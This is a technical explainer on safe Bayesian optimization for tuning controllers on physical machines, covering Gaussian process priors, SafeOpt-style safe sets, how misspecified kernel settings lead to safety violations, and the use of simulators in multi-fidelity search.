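# Simulators, transferred data and meta-learned priors in safe Bayesian optimization

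## Safe Bayesian optimization and what it asks of a prior

Bayesian optimization is a method for finding good settings of a system when each trial takes time, costs money or causes wear. It fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses that model to choose the next one. Safe Bayesian optimization also requires that no trial break a safety limit, although nobody knows beforehand exactly which settings would break it. Engineers use it mostly to tune controllers on real machines, and researchers have also tried it on deep brain stimulation and on a particle accelerator.

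Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned two gains of a drone's position controller. One gain multiplies the position error and the other the velocity, and the sum of the two products sets the requested pitch angle. In each trial the drone had five seconds to move one metre and was scored on tracking error and control effort. The starting gains, (−0.4, −0.4), kept it stable but tracked badly. Lower gains made it unstable, and positive gains were certain to crash it. The 10,000 candidate pairs, from −0.6 to 0.1 in each gain, included gains that would crash the drone. Ordinary Bayesian optimization would have started at (0.1, 0.1), where its model was least certain, and that controller is unstable. The safe version made 30 flights, none of which scored below the safety threshold, and ended with a fast, smooth response.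 One series of 30 flights cannot establish a failure rate, but it illustrates the task, which is to improve a safe controller without testing unsafe ones.

The task is to maximize a function f(x) while every tested setting x satisfies q(x) ≥ 0, where both f and the constraint function q are unknown. Each trial returns a noisy measurement of f and of q. On the drone, one score served for both, so q was the score minus the threshold. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026), a review of 110 hardware studies, separates this problem from constrained Bayesian optimization, where only the final answer has to satisfy the constraint and violations along the way are acceptable. If a crash only wastes an experimental run, a method that tolerates a few crashes can explore more boldly and may well find a better controller. The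 safe variant suits cases where a single violation breaks the machine or harms a patient.

No algorithm can meet the requirement without prior assumptions. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, give two reasons. Unless at least one setting is known to be safe, the first trial may already fail. And if q can jump arbitrarily, a safe result at one setting provides no information about its neighbours. The usual remedy is to start from a safe seed, which is one or more settings that the engineer already knows to be safe, and to model how smoothly q varies.

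### The model and the safe set

That model is nearly always a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions. A mean function and a kernel define it. The mean function m(x) is the expected value of q at x before any data are collected. The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the values at two settings, and it encodes the assumption that similar settings give similar results. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, ν·exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the two settings. The lengthscale ℓ controls how quickly the covariance falls with distance, and the kernel variance ν controls how much q is likely to differ from the prior mean. The prior consists of the mean, the kernel and its parameters, and the assumed noise level.

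Data then turn the prior into a posterior. After some tests, let K be the matrix of kernel values between the tested settings, c(x) the vector of kernel values between x and those settings, r the measurements minus their prior means, and s² the noise variance. The posterior mean and variance are

μ(x) = m(x) + c(x)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹r

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹c(x)

The variance depends on the prior and on which points were tested, but not on the measured values. A surprising measurement therefore changes the prediction without increasing its uncertainty, unless someone refits the kernel settings.

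These two quantities give a lower confidence bound, μ(x) − βσ(x), and an upper confidence bound, μ(x) + βσ(x), where the confidence multiplier β is the number of standard deviations between the mean and each bound. The safe set contains every setting whose lower bound on q is at least 0, and the algorithm may test only settings in this set.

For the drone, Berkenkamp and colleagues used β = 2 and a Matérn kernel, which assumes rougher functions than the squared-exponential kernel. They set the lengthscale to 0.05 for both gains because, in their view, changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 produces a very different controller. The prior standard deviation was 5 percent of the starting controller's performance, and the noise standard deviation was 10 percent. They describe these numbers as prior assumptions. When in doubt, they advise choosing a large variance and a short lengthscale, which is more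 cautious but requires more experiments.

### Enlarging the safe set

Most later algorithms descend from SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause introduced in 2015. In each round, SafeOpt computes the safe set and identifies two groups of settings within it. Potential maximizers are settings whose upper bound on f is at least the best lower bound on f in the safe set, so they could still be the optimum. Potential expanders are settings where a favourable measurement would let the algorithm certify new settings as safe. To find them, the drone version adds an artificial measurement at a setting's upper bound on q and checks whether any setting outside the safe set would then count as safe. SafeOpt tests the setting with the widest confidence interval in either group, then updates the GP. The original version also required a known Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the function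 can change. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped it because it was one more number to tune, and robotics has largely followed them.

SafeOpt explores in every direction, including those that don't lead to better values of f. Turchetta and colleagues designed GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration) to avoid this. Alongside the safe set, it keeps a larger, optimistic set of settings that could still prove safe if q is near its upper bound. An ordinary optimizer that ignores safety proposes a candidate from the optimistic set. If the candidate is already in the safe set, GoOSE tests it. Otherwise GoOSE tests safe settings that are informative about the candidate until it either enters the safe set or drops out of the optimistic one, in which case the optimizer proposes another. On random test functions, 40 in one dimension and 10 in two, GoOSE converged faster than SafeOpt and its two-stage successor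 StageOpt. The gap was larger in two dimensions, where the boundary of the safe set has more points that don't matter for the optimum. The test functions were sampled from a GP with a stated kernel, which is about the most favorable setting for a GP method.

Both algorithms can explore only the region they can reach from the seed through a chain of safe tests. They therefore cannot find a better optimum across an unsafe gap, however many trials they run.

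### The assumptions behind the safety proofs

A confidence bound protects the machine only if q lies above it. *Transductive Active Learning* (Hübotter, Treven and colleagues, 2024) presents the two standard ways to argue that it does.

In the first case, q is a random draw from the GP itself, with known mean and kernel and Gaussian noise of known variance. The posterior is then exact, so at any single setting, q falls below μ − 2σ with probability about 2.3 percent. A search tests many settings, all of which must be safe, so a guarantee for the whole run needs a larger β than a guarantee for one setting.

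The second treats q as a fixed function with nothing random about it except the measurement noise. It assumes that q belongs to the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel, roughly the functions one can build by adding up weighted copies of the kernel centred at different points. The RKHS norm measures how much kernel material a function needs. For a finite sum with weights αᵢ and centres xᵢ, its square is the double sum of αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ). Functions that swing sharply over a short distance have large norms. If the norm of q is at most B, a widely used bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for all settings and all rounds at once, when

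β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

Here R limits the size of the noise, and γ is the most information that the measurements so far could have given about a function under this kernel. Turchetta and colleagues use the same kind of bound to prove that GoOSE is safe.

Practice mostly departs from this formula. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation of SafeOpt they know of replaced it with a rule of thumb, typically a constant β of 2, 3 or 4. The theoretical value is often so large that exploration stops, and nobody has a good way to derive B from ordinary engineering knowledge. To test the rule of thumb, they generated 100 functions of RKHS norm 10 and fitted GPs with the same kernel that had generated them. With β = 2, the true function left the confidence band somewhere in an average of 2,727 of every 10,000 data sets,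 with wide variation between functions. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function built in the same way, and it tested at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 of those runs. This second experiment used only one function and a demanding safety threshold, just a fifth of a standard deviation below the function's average value. Still, for a norm of 10 the formula requires β above 10 even before accounting for noise, so its proof does not cover β = 2.

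Both arguments assume that someone has already supplied a prior. Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, object that the methods assume they are given a correct GP prior, while in practice people choose kernel settings very conservatively or by trial and error, which is awkward when errors cause damage. Stenger and colleagues found that many safe Bayesian optimization studies fix the kernel settings before the first trial, and add that it is often unclear how to determine them for a truly unknown function. Recent theory still has this requirement. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) starts with a given kernel and a non-empty set of safe samples. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally, for learning a system's dynamics, that safe exploration is ill-posed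 without prior knowledge.

### One observation, worked through

A small example shows how much depends on the prior. The GP has zero mean and the squared-exponential kernel exp(−d²/2ℓ²), which has variance 1. There is no measurement noise, and β = 2. Before any test, the lower bound on q is −2 everywhere, so the safe set is empty and the search cannot start without a seed. Testing the seed then gives q = 1.5.

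Consider another setting at distance d, and write ρ = exp(−d²/2ℓ²) for its correlation with the seed. The posterior mean there is 1.5ρ and the posterior standard deviation is √(1 − ρ²). The algorithm may test that setting when

1.5ρ − 2√(1 − ρ²) ≥ 0

Squaring gives 2.25ρ² ≥ 4(1 − ρ²), so ρ² ≥ 0.64 and ρ ≥ 0.8. The correlation falls to 0.8 at a distance of ℓ√(2 ln 1.25), or 0.67 lengthscales, which is where the safe set ends. If the search then tests a setting at that edge and again finds 1.5, the safe set grows by another 0.70 lengthscales in the same direction. The search therefore crosses a wide domain in many short steps, each of which needs a physical trial.

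For a zero prior mean and an observation y, the reach is ℓ√(ln(1 + y²/(β²ν))). The table varies one part of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Correlation needed | Reach in lengthscales |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Observation of 0.5 instead of 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| β = 3 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| β = 10 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Kernel variance 4 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Prior mean 1 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

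An observation of exactly 0 gives a reach of zero. For this reason, Berkenkamp and colleagues could not set the drone's safety threshold at the starting controller's own performance, because the algorithm could then never have certified a neighbouring setting. Practitioners avoid the theoretical multiplier because it makes the steps too short. With a norm bound of 10 and no noise, each step shrinks to less than a quarter of its length, as the row for β = 10 shows.

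The example also shows what a bound on the RKHS norm rules out. Without noise, β = 2 is a valid multiplier for every function whose norm is at most 2. A function that equals 1.5 at the seed and −1.5 at the edge of the safe set has a norm of at least 4.7, so this bound excludes it. If the real machine behaves like that function, the algorithm will still test the edge, and nothing in the calculation before that test will indicate a problem.

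Every reach in the table is a multiple of ℓ, so doubling the lengthscale doubles the permitted step, whether or not q is really that smooth. The prior mean can have an even larger effect. If it is 2 or higher, the lower bound is non-negative everywhere before the first trial, and the algorithm may test any setting. Measurements outweigh the prior only gradually, and only near the settings where they were made.

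This is why better priors are so useful, and they have three main sources. The first is a simulator, whose predictions can serve as the prior mean or provide extra data without more hardware trials. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggested in 2015 that even an inaccurate model of the drone could improve the prior and speed up the search. The second is data from earlier tasks, such as the tuning record of a similar machine. The third is meta-learning, which fits the prior itself to data from many related tasks. Researchers in robotics and control have made little use of these sources in the prior mean. Of the 110 hardware studies that Stenger and colleagues reviewed, only three reported a mean other than zero or a constant.

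A proof can use a prior from any of these sources only if the prior is linked to the real system. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* places the RKHS bound on the difference between the true function and the prior mean. It then doesn't matter where the mean comes from, as long as its error can be reliably bounded.

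## Which errors in a prior cause violations and which only slow the search

A reliable bound on the prior's error is seldom available. Without one, the effect of a wrong prior on the search depends on which of the two unknown functions it describes, f or q, and on the direction of the error.

### Objective and constraint

Most safe algorithms use one model for the objective f and another for the constraint q. Rothfuss and colleagues do this and compute the safe set from the posterior of q alone.

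If the prior for f comes from a simulator that puts the best controller in the wrong corner of the domain, the search will lean towards that corner and reach the real optimum later than it would have with a flat prior. Each trial still has to pass the same test on q. If the bounds on f are too narrow, the loss can be larger than a delay, because SafeOpt can drop the true optimum from its potential maximizers and never test it. *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Ziomek, Adachi and Osborne, 2024) illustrates this for ordinary Bayesian optimization in one dimension. With a lengthscale fitted by maximum likelihood to five points of a function with a hidden peak at 0.3, the optimizer kept choosing x = 1. With the right lengthscale it found the peak. On a machine, missing the peak in this way would mean a mediocre controller but no damage.

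The model of f can still affect safety, though. It cannot change the safe set for given data, but it does influence which safe settings the algorithm tests. That is harmless while the bounds on q hold. If they fail in some region, a prior for f that favours that region will send more trials there and so affect the number of violations, even though the error is in the model of q. The two models can also share parts. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* uses independent GPs for the reward and the constraints but builds them all with a single kernel k, so a lengthscale chosen with the reward in mind also sets the confidence bounds on safety.

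The most important exception occurs when f and q are the same measured quantity, as in the original SafeOpt and on the drone. There is then only one GP, so the prior's predictions about performance are also its predictions about safety. A simulator that underestimates a controller's tracking error therefore enlarges the estimated safe set.

### The direction of the error

Errors in the model of q can make the confidence bounds too wide, which uses up extra trials, or too narrow, which causes violations. The example with one observation shows how each setting affects the bounds. In that example, the GP had zero mean, variance 1 and no noise, β was 2, and the seed gave q = 1.5. Suppose q is a draw from this GP with lengthscale 1, and an engineer gets one setting of the model wrong.

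If the model uses a lengthscale of 2 when the true one is 1, the safe set extends 1.34 from the seed instead of 0.67. At its edge, the model gives a correlation with the seed of 0.8, a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The safety threshold of zero is two standard deviations below that mean, so the model's probability of a violation is 2.3 percent. The true correlation at this distance is only 0.41, which gives a mean of 0.61, a standard deviation of 0.91 and a 25 percent probability of a violation. With a lengthscale four times too long, the true probability at the edge is 48 percent, about the same as for an untested setting picked at random. With a lengthscale of 0.5, the safe set extends only 0.33 from the seed, and the true probability of a violation there is about six in a million.

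The table does the same for the other settings. In every row, the probability of a violation at the edge is 2.3 percent under the model.

| Setting | In the model | In truth | Reach | True violation probability at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthscale | 2 | 1 | 1.34 | 25% |
| Lengthscale | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.0006% |
| Kernel variance | 0.25 | 1 | 1.09 | 16% |
| Kernel variance | 4 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.003% |
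| Noise standard deviation | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 8.5% |
| Noise standard deviation | 0.5 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.009% |
| Prior mean | 1 | 0 | 0.79 | 5.4% |
| Prior mean | −1 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.1% |

Overestimating the lengthscale is more dangerous than underestimating it. Fiedler and colleagues tested SafeOpt on 100 random functions, with 10,000 runs of 20 trials on each. They used a theoretically valid formula for β and the functions' true RKHS norm, but a lengthscale four times too long. The article reports violations in 12.57 percent of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs for the worst function. An average cannot exceed the worst case, so at least one of these numbers is wrong, and the experiment supports the direction of the effect better than its size. With a lengthscale a fifth of the true one, the search found worse settings, and Fiedler and colleagues mention no violations. They also tried a squared-exponential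 kernel on functions that came from a rougher Matérn kernel, with the correct lengthscale, and saw essentially no difference. They suspect that the lengthscale matters more than the kernel family.

Advice for ordinary Bayesian optimization can therefore mislead in the safe setting. Stenger and colleagues note that pushing the fitted lengthscale towards larger values has worked very well in practice, even with many parameters. That is reasonable for the objective f, but for the constraint q it enlarges every step the algorithm may take. When a model borrows data from a simulator or an earlier machine, overstating the task correlation tends to have a similar effect, because the model then gives too much weight to measurements made elsewhere.

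Assuming too short a lengthscale is the cautious error, but it can also slow the search, and the effect grows with the number of parameters. For the squared-exponential kernel, the bound on information gain that Ziomek and colleagues use grows as 1/ℓᵈ in d dimensions. When tuning a controller with three gains, halving the lengthscale multiplies this bound by eight, which increases the amount of exploration the theory allows for.

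**Kernel variance.** Here too small is dangerous. Without noise, the variance doesn't affect the posterior mean, and multiplying it by four simply doubles every standard deviation. This has the same effect as doubling β, or doubling the norm bound B in the theoretical formula. Experiments with a wrong B therefore show what a wrong variance does. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt on 100 functions of norm 10 with three values of B and a permitted failure probability of 1 percent:

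| Norm bound B (true norm 10) | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.4% | 3.2% | 88.8% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.4% | 82.5% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.3% | 76.7% |

Final performance is how far the chosen setting lies above the safety threshold, as a share of what the best setting would achieve. In the first row, the average violation rate is within the permitted 1 percent, but one function has more than thirteen times that rate. Someone tuning a single machine faces one function, so the worst-case column is more relevant. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as safety rests on a numerical bound on the RKHS norm.

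The optimistic prior also performs best, which is a recurring problem. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) gave SafeOpt the wrong kernel bandwidth and a norm bound that would have been right for the true kernel. In 50 trials, SafeOpt came closer to the optimum than the paper's own method, which reached about 87.5 percent of it, but SafeOpt violated the safety requirement during the search. An engineer who judged the two priors only by the final controller would therefore choose the optimistic one, despite its safety violations.

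**Noise level.** If the assumed noise is too low, the GP gives a lucky reading nearly full weight when predicting neighbouring points. If it is too high, the bounds widen and the search slows. Noise is the easiest of the four settings to get right because an engineer can measure it before the search by testing the seed several times, as Stenger and colleagues suggest.

The standard confidence intervals assume equally strong noise at every setting, but a noise level estimated at the seed may not hold elsewhere. A controller close to instability may well give more scattered results than one in the middle of the safe region, and the estimate would then be too low at the settings where the algorithm tries to expand.

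The RKHS argument uses both the assumed noise variance s² and the bound R on the real noise. Fiedler and colleagues use a formula in which the noise part of β is proportional to R/s. An unrealistic s² then does not invalidate the bounds, because β compensates for it, and of the two only R has to be right. A constant β of 2 does not compensate for an unrealistic s².

**Prior mean.** A prior mean that is too high is dangerous. In the table, an error of 1 has a smaller effect than doubling the lengthscale, but only because that edge lies close to a measurement. Stenger and colleagues point out that the posterior mean returns to the prior mean far from the data. If the true mean is 0, half of the distant settings are unsafe, and a prior mean of 2 or more would classify them all as safe.

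### When a cautious prior makes the search less cautious

Judging by the table, erring on the side of pessimism when in doubt is a sound first guide, though it fails in some cases, most clearly for the prior mean. Rothfuss and colleagues state the rule for the variance and the lengthscale. A small variance or a long lengthscale makes the model overconfident, while a large variance or a short lengthscale slows the search.

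With a single noise-free measurement y at the setting x₀, and a kernel variance of 1, the prediction at a neighbour x with correlation ρ is

μ(x) = m(x) + ρ(y − m(x₀))

When two settings are positively correlated, lowering the prior mean at the tested setting raises the GP's prediction at its neighbour. Suppose the measurement is 1.5 and the correlation is 0.8. If the prior mean is 0 at both settings, the neighbour's predicted value is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 and its lower bound is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, just enough to pass. If the prior mean is instead −0.5 at the tested setting and still 0 at the neighbour, the measurement exceeds the prior mean by 2. The neighbour's predicted value then rises to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and its lower bound to 0.4.

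The pessimistic prior mean at the tested setting has made the predictions beside it too optimistic. If the prior mean is also 0 at every setting further out, the safe set now ends at 0.83 lengthscales instead of 0.67. When the true mean is 0 everywhere, the probability of a violation at the new edge is 6.7 percent, not the 2.3 percent that the model predicts.

A simulator could easily produce such a prior, for example by exaggerating the vibration at the gains currently in use while being about right for the others. The first trial on the machine then vibrates less than predicted, and the GP raises its safety estimates at settings where the simulator had no bias. Safety at x depends on the error in m(x) − ρm(x₀), which can be positive even when m is never too high.

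Lowering the mean by the same amount c everywhere is much safer. After one measurement, it reduces the prediction at the neighbour by c(1 − ρ). It still isn't strictly safe with several measurements. Midway between two tests, each one lengthscale away, the GP's weights on the two measurements add up to 1.07, so lowering the prior mean by 1 everywhere raises the prediction there by 0.07. The effect is small, but it shows that a lower prior mean does not always lower the confidence bound.

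Short lengthscales are cautious in the table because the prior mean lies at the safety limit, so no setting is treated as safe until a measurement shows that it is. If the prior mean already certifies some settings as safe, a short lengthscale can allow violations, because a measurement that reveals danger rules out only nearby settings.

When the prior mean is well above the safety limit, a lengthscale that is too short can cause violations. With a prior mean of 2.5, a variance of 1 and β = 2, the whole domain passes the safety check before the first trial. Suppose the first test gives 0, exactly at the limit. Under the true lengthscale of 1, a setting at distance 1 now has a mean of 0.98, a standard deviation of 0.80 and a lower bound of −0.61, so the algorithm may not test it. If the model uses a lengthscale of 0.5, the same setting has a mean of 2.16 and a lower bound of 0.18. The algorithm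 may then test it, although the true probability of a violation is 11 percent, compared with 1.5 percent in the model. Overstating the noise level weakens the effect of a bad reading in much the same way. Using a simulator's predictions as the prior mean creates the same risk wherever the simulator predicts a comfortable margin.

Rothfuss and colleagues hint at a related limit in a footnote. Their search for good kernel settings relies on the bounds becoming more reliable as the variance rises and the lengthscale falls. For the lengthscale, they call this an empirical heuristic that holds in almost all cases if the kernel variance is at least as large as the variance of the measurements. The condition matters because, with a very short lengthscale, the bounds away from the data are the prior's bounds, m ± β√ν, and their reliability depends on m and ν.

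Shortening the lengthscale can increase a function's RKHS norm, so an engineer who shortens it to be safer but leaves the norm bound B unchanged may lose the safety guarantee. Ziomek and colleagues account for this by multiplying B by (ℓ₀/ℓ)^(d/2) when the lengthscale falls from ℓ₀ to ℓ. With two parameters (d = 2), halving the lengthscale may double the norm.

Increasing the lengthscale is worse, because there may then be no valid B at all. A single squared-exponential bump with lengthscale 1 has an infinite norm under the same kernel with a lengthscale of √2 or more. The example with lengthscale 2 exceeds this threshold, so no multiplier from the formula would have fixed it. Fiedler and colleagues point out more generally that choosing the right kernel family does not guarantee that the function belongs to the model's RKHS, because the wrong kernel settings can exclude it.

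### Whether data correct a wrong prior

Measurements can largely correct a poor prior for f. As they accumulate, the posterior moves towards the truth, and the software can refit the kernel hyperparameters after every trial. Stenger and colleagues report that many applications of ordinary Bayesian optimization perform well without any prior knowledge of these hyperparameters, because they adapt them during the search. A poor start uses up some trials, but later trials make up for it. Measurements also correct the prior for q at settings close to many of them, where the prior has little weight left.

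The risk comes before the data can correct the lengthscale. The likelihood of the single measurement at the seed depends on the prior mean, the kernel variance and the noise, but not on the lengthscale, which only describes how two settings relate. Refitting to that measurement cannot improve the lengthscale, so the first step away from the seed relies entirely on the assumed value. In the example with lengthscale 2, that step carries the 25 percent risk.

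The second measurement does not help much either. Its average value under the true GP is 0.61, and a reading of 0.61 is almost equally likely under both lengthscales, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.07 in favour of the true one. To favour the true lengthscale by ten to one, the reading would have to fall below −0.33 or rise above 3.6. The low reading has a probability of 15 percent and the high one less than 0.1 percent, so a reading that clearly corrects the prior is nearly always a low one, which is a violation that the prior was supposed to prevent.

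Suppose the second reading is indeed 0.61 and nobody refits the hyperparameters. The prediction beyond that reading drops, and the model, still with lengthscale 2, now allows settings up to 1.81 from the seed. This step is shorter than the first, but the true probability of a violation at the new edge is 24 percent, practically the same as at the old one. The low reading has corrected the mean but not the standard deviation, which is still far too small at the edge.

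*Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) reports that violations occur primarily while the algorithm is expanding the safe set, when it deliberately probes the boundary. A shorter lengthscale or wider confidence bounds reduce these violations but usually require more evaluations. Stenger and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Wischnewski and colleagues, which reported safety violations from misspecified GP settings, as the reason many later studies fix the settings in advance. Fixing them prevents a bad fit on three or four points from suddenly enlarging the safe set, but a wrong choice then stays in place for the whole run.

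More data would not settle whether the lengthscale is right, even if the early trials went well, because a safe algorithm collects data only inside the safe set. Ziomek and colleagues warn that a lengthscale fitted to the points seen so far can be wrong if the function is less smooth in unexplored regions. Ordinary Bayesian optimization can sample those regions, but a safe algorithm cannot sample beyond the safety limit, where a controller may behave quite differently. If a system's response changes gently while it is stable and abruptly once it is not, the measurements will support a long lengthscale right up to the last safe test. Data from earlier safe searches have the same gap. Rothfuss and colleagues used SafeOpt to generate records that imitate such data, and those records contain only safe observations.

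Over-cautious priors are also hard to correct. In the experiments with B = 20, two thirds of the runs never began to explore, so they gathered no new information that could have shown the bound to be too large. This hurts only performance, but it means that starting with a cautious prior and letting the data relax it can fail at the first step.

Some algorithms handle an unknown lengthscale by starting with a long one and introducing shorter ones over time. A-GP-UCB, an earlier method that Ziomek and colleagues discuss, shortens the lengthscale steadily, so the model eventually becomes flexible enough to contain the true function. Their own method adds shorter lengthscales but keeps using the longer ones, which avoids needless exploration. Both methods have guarantees on regret, the total loss compared with always testing the optimum. Starting with long lengthscales suits that goal because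 a few early mistakes add little to a long sum. It is the wrong order for safety, because the model assumes the most smoothness in the first trials, when it has the fewest measurements to correct it. Fiedler and colleagues point out that A-GP-UCB might test unsafe settings.

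## Trading simulator runs against physical experiments

A safe search cannot measure beyond the safety limit on the machine, but an engineer can explore that region in a simulator, where an unstable controller damages nothing. A simulator is only partly right, and its fidelity is how closely it agrees with the real system. Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization combines a less accurate source that takes few resources to evaluate with a more accurate one that takes many. Do and Zhang (2023), in their review *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, recommend it whenever the objective takes many resources to evaluate and a low-fidelity model exists or can be built. They write about engineering design, where the more accurate source may itself be a computation, such as a Ford crash simulation that took 36 to 160 hours. A poor choice of setting there wastes computer time, whereas in controller tuning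 the more accurate source is the machine, which a poor choice can break.

### One model for both sources

Marco, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual vs. Real*, put the simulator and the machine into a single GP. Write s(x) for the simulated result at setting x and e(x) for the simulator's error. The result on the machine is

g(x) = s(x) + e(x)

The two parts are independent and have their own kernels, k_sim and k_err. Let i be 0 for a simulation and 1 for a physical test. The covariance between a result at x from source i and a result at x′ from source j is then

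k_sim(x, x′) + i·j·k_err(x, x′)

The product i·j equals 1 only when both results come from the machine. Two physical tests therefore share the simulator part and the error part, while a simulation and a physical test share only the simulator part.

For this reason, simulation alone cannot determine how the machine will behave. Suppose an engineer simulates every setting without noise and so knows s exactly. The model of the machine is then an ordinary GP with kernel k_err, whose prior mean is s(x) plus the expected error. Its variance at every setting is still k_err(x, x), and only physical tests can reduce it. The dangerous mistakes in this model are setting the error variance too small and the error lengthscale too long.

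Simulations can expand the safe set when the model is applied to the constraint function q. If the simulator's error has mean zero and standard deviation τ, a setting far from any physical test passes the safety check when its simulated q is at least βτ. With τ = 0.5 and β = 2, a simulated q of 1 is enough. If the true τ is 1, the probability of a violation at that setting is 16 percent, compared with 2.3 percent under the model.

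The prediction also depends on how the model expresses the error. Marco and colleagues model the true function as the simulator s plus an error e. In their experiments, Song, Chen and Yue (2018), in *A General Framework for Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, instead model the low-fidelity source as the true function plus an error. If the true function has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.25, a simulated reading of 1.5 then predicts 1.2 for the true function, because the model attributes part of the reading to the error. With the same two variances for s and e, Marco and colleagues' form predicts the full 1.5. Applied to q, their form therefore predicts the same margin on the machine as in simulation.

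### Information per unit of effort

Marco and colleagues named their algorithm Multi-fidelity Entropy Search. It extends Entropy Search, a form of Bayesian optimization that chooses each test for what it should reveal about the location of the optimum. It works as follows:

1. From the GP, compute the probability that each setting is the optimum on the real machine.
2. Compute the entropy of this distribution, which is high when many settings could be the optimum and low when one stands out.
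3. For every setting and both sources, calculate how much one more result should reduce the entropy.
4. Divide each expected reduction by the effort of that source, for example its running time, and run the option with the highest ratio.
5. Update the GP and repeat until the best guess stops changing, then test that guess on the machine.

Without the division in step 4, the algorithm would always choose the machine, because a physical result gives information about both parts of the sum. Marco and colleagues argue that the effort values need no tuning. If the simulator's effort value is set too high, the search may run more physical tests than necessary but still find the optimum.

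Suppose a simulation has effort 1 and a physical test has effort 10. The table follows four rounds with invented gains.

| Round | Expected gain, simulation | Gain per effort | Expected gain, physical test | Gain per effort | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.10 | Simulate |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.0 | 0.10 | Simulate |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.0 | 0.10 | Physical test |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.06 | Simulate |

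The method runs a simulation as long as its expected gain is more than a tenth of the gain from a physical test. By round 3, earlier simulations have provided most of what the simulator can contribute, so the expected gain from another one falls below this threshold and the method runs a physical test. That test makes another physical test less valuable, so the method returns to simulation. A two-stage procedure that runs all simulations before any physical tests could not switch back.

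Other multi-fidelity methods use similar ratios. *A Fused Gaussian Process Bandit Framework for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes the common strategy as exploring broadly with cheap evaluations and refining promising regions with expensive ones, and it cites rules that maximize expected improvement per unit cost. Song and colleagues measure information about the whole target function instead of its optimum. Their algorithm makes cheap queries until the budget runs out, an expensive query offers a better ratio, or the total information gained per unit cost falls below a threshold. It then uses any standard optimizer to choose one point at which to evaluate the target.

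Song and colleagues also found that the assumed costs can matter a great deal. In a cosmology problem, the costs taken from earlier work depended partly on the size of a numerical grid, though that size did not affect the result. When they corrected the costs, a competing method, MF-GP-UCB, did much worse, while their own still performed well.

### The cart-pole experiment

Marco and colleagues tested their algorithm on a motorized cart that must keep a pole upright. They reduced the controller's four gains to two parameters by deriving the gains from a linear model of the system. The simulator was a nonlinear model from the manufacturer. They assigned an effort of 30 to each physical test, which lasted 30 seconds, and an effort of 1 to each simulation, which took about a second. The objective to minimize averaged the squared deviations from balance and the squared motor voltage.

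If a controller broke the limits on the system's state or motor input, the experimenters classed it as unstable, and the system switched back to a poor but working controller. They recorded a fixed cost of 0.06 for a failure on the machine and 0.04 for one in simulation. Both were higher than the cost of the worst stable controller in their initial tests. The prior means matched these penalties, so the model predicted that every untried controller would be unstable.

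The baseline was ordinary Entropy Search, which used only physical tests. Over ten runs of each method, Multi-fidelity Entropy Search needed an average of 2.7 physical tests and 11.9 simulations, while Entropy Search needed 3.5 physical tests. Multi-fidelity Entropy Search thus used 23 percent fewer physical tests, but only about 12 percent less total effort on the paper's own scale. Its final controllers had a 33 percent lower cost on average.

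Much of that difference probably comes from failures. Entropy Search ended with an unstable controller in four of its ten runs, and each of those counted as 0.06, a penalty the experimenters had chosen. Multi-fidelity Entropy Search ended with a stable controller in all ten of its runs. This is moderate evidence that it is more reliable. If the two methods were equally reliable, all four failures would fall on the same method about 9 percent of the time. Marco and colleagues report how many physical tests each method used but not how many of those tests were unstable, so it is unclear whether simulation made the search itself safer.

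### Pricing a physical test and forbidding one

Marco and colleagues allow the effort value of a physical test to include wear as well as time, but they give every setting the same value. A controller that balances the pole gently and one that drives the cart into its end stop both have an effort of 30. Raising the value to 300 would delay physical tests without making them safer. The algorithm would simulate until the expected gain from a simulation fell below a three-hundredth of the gain from a physical test, and it would then run the most informative physical test, whether or not the controller was stable. An effort value that rose with the predicted risk of failure would help, but enough expected information could still outweigh any finite value. With a safe set, the algorithm never tests an excluded setting, however informative the test would be.

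Suppose the cart-pole search had used a safe set with a cost limit of 0.05, a little below the penalty for instability, so that q is 0.05 minus the cost. Marco and colleagues assumed an average simulator error of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.0196. With β = 2, even a controller with a simulated cost of zero would have an upper bound of 0.059 on its real cost, so simulations alone could not have made any controller eligible for a physical test. The search would have had to expand from a known safe controller through physical tests, with the simulator only shifting the predictions.

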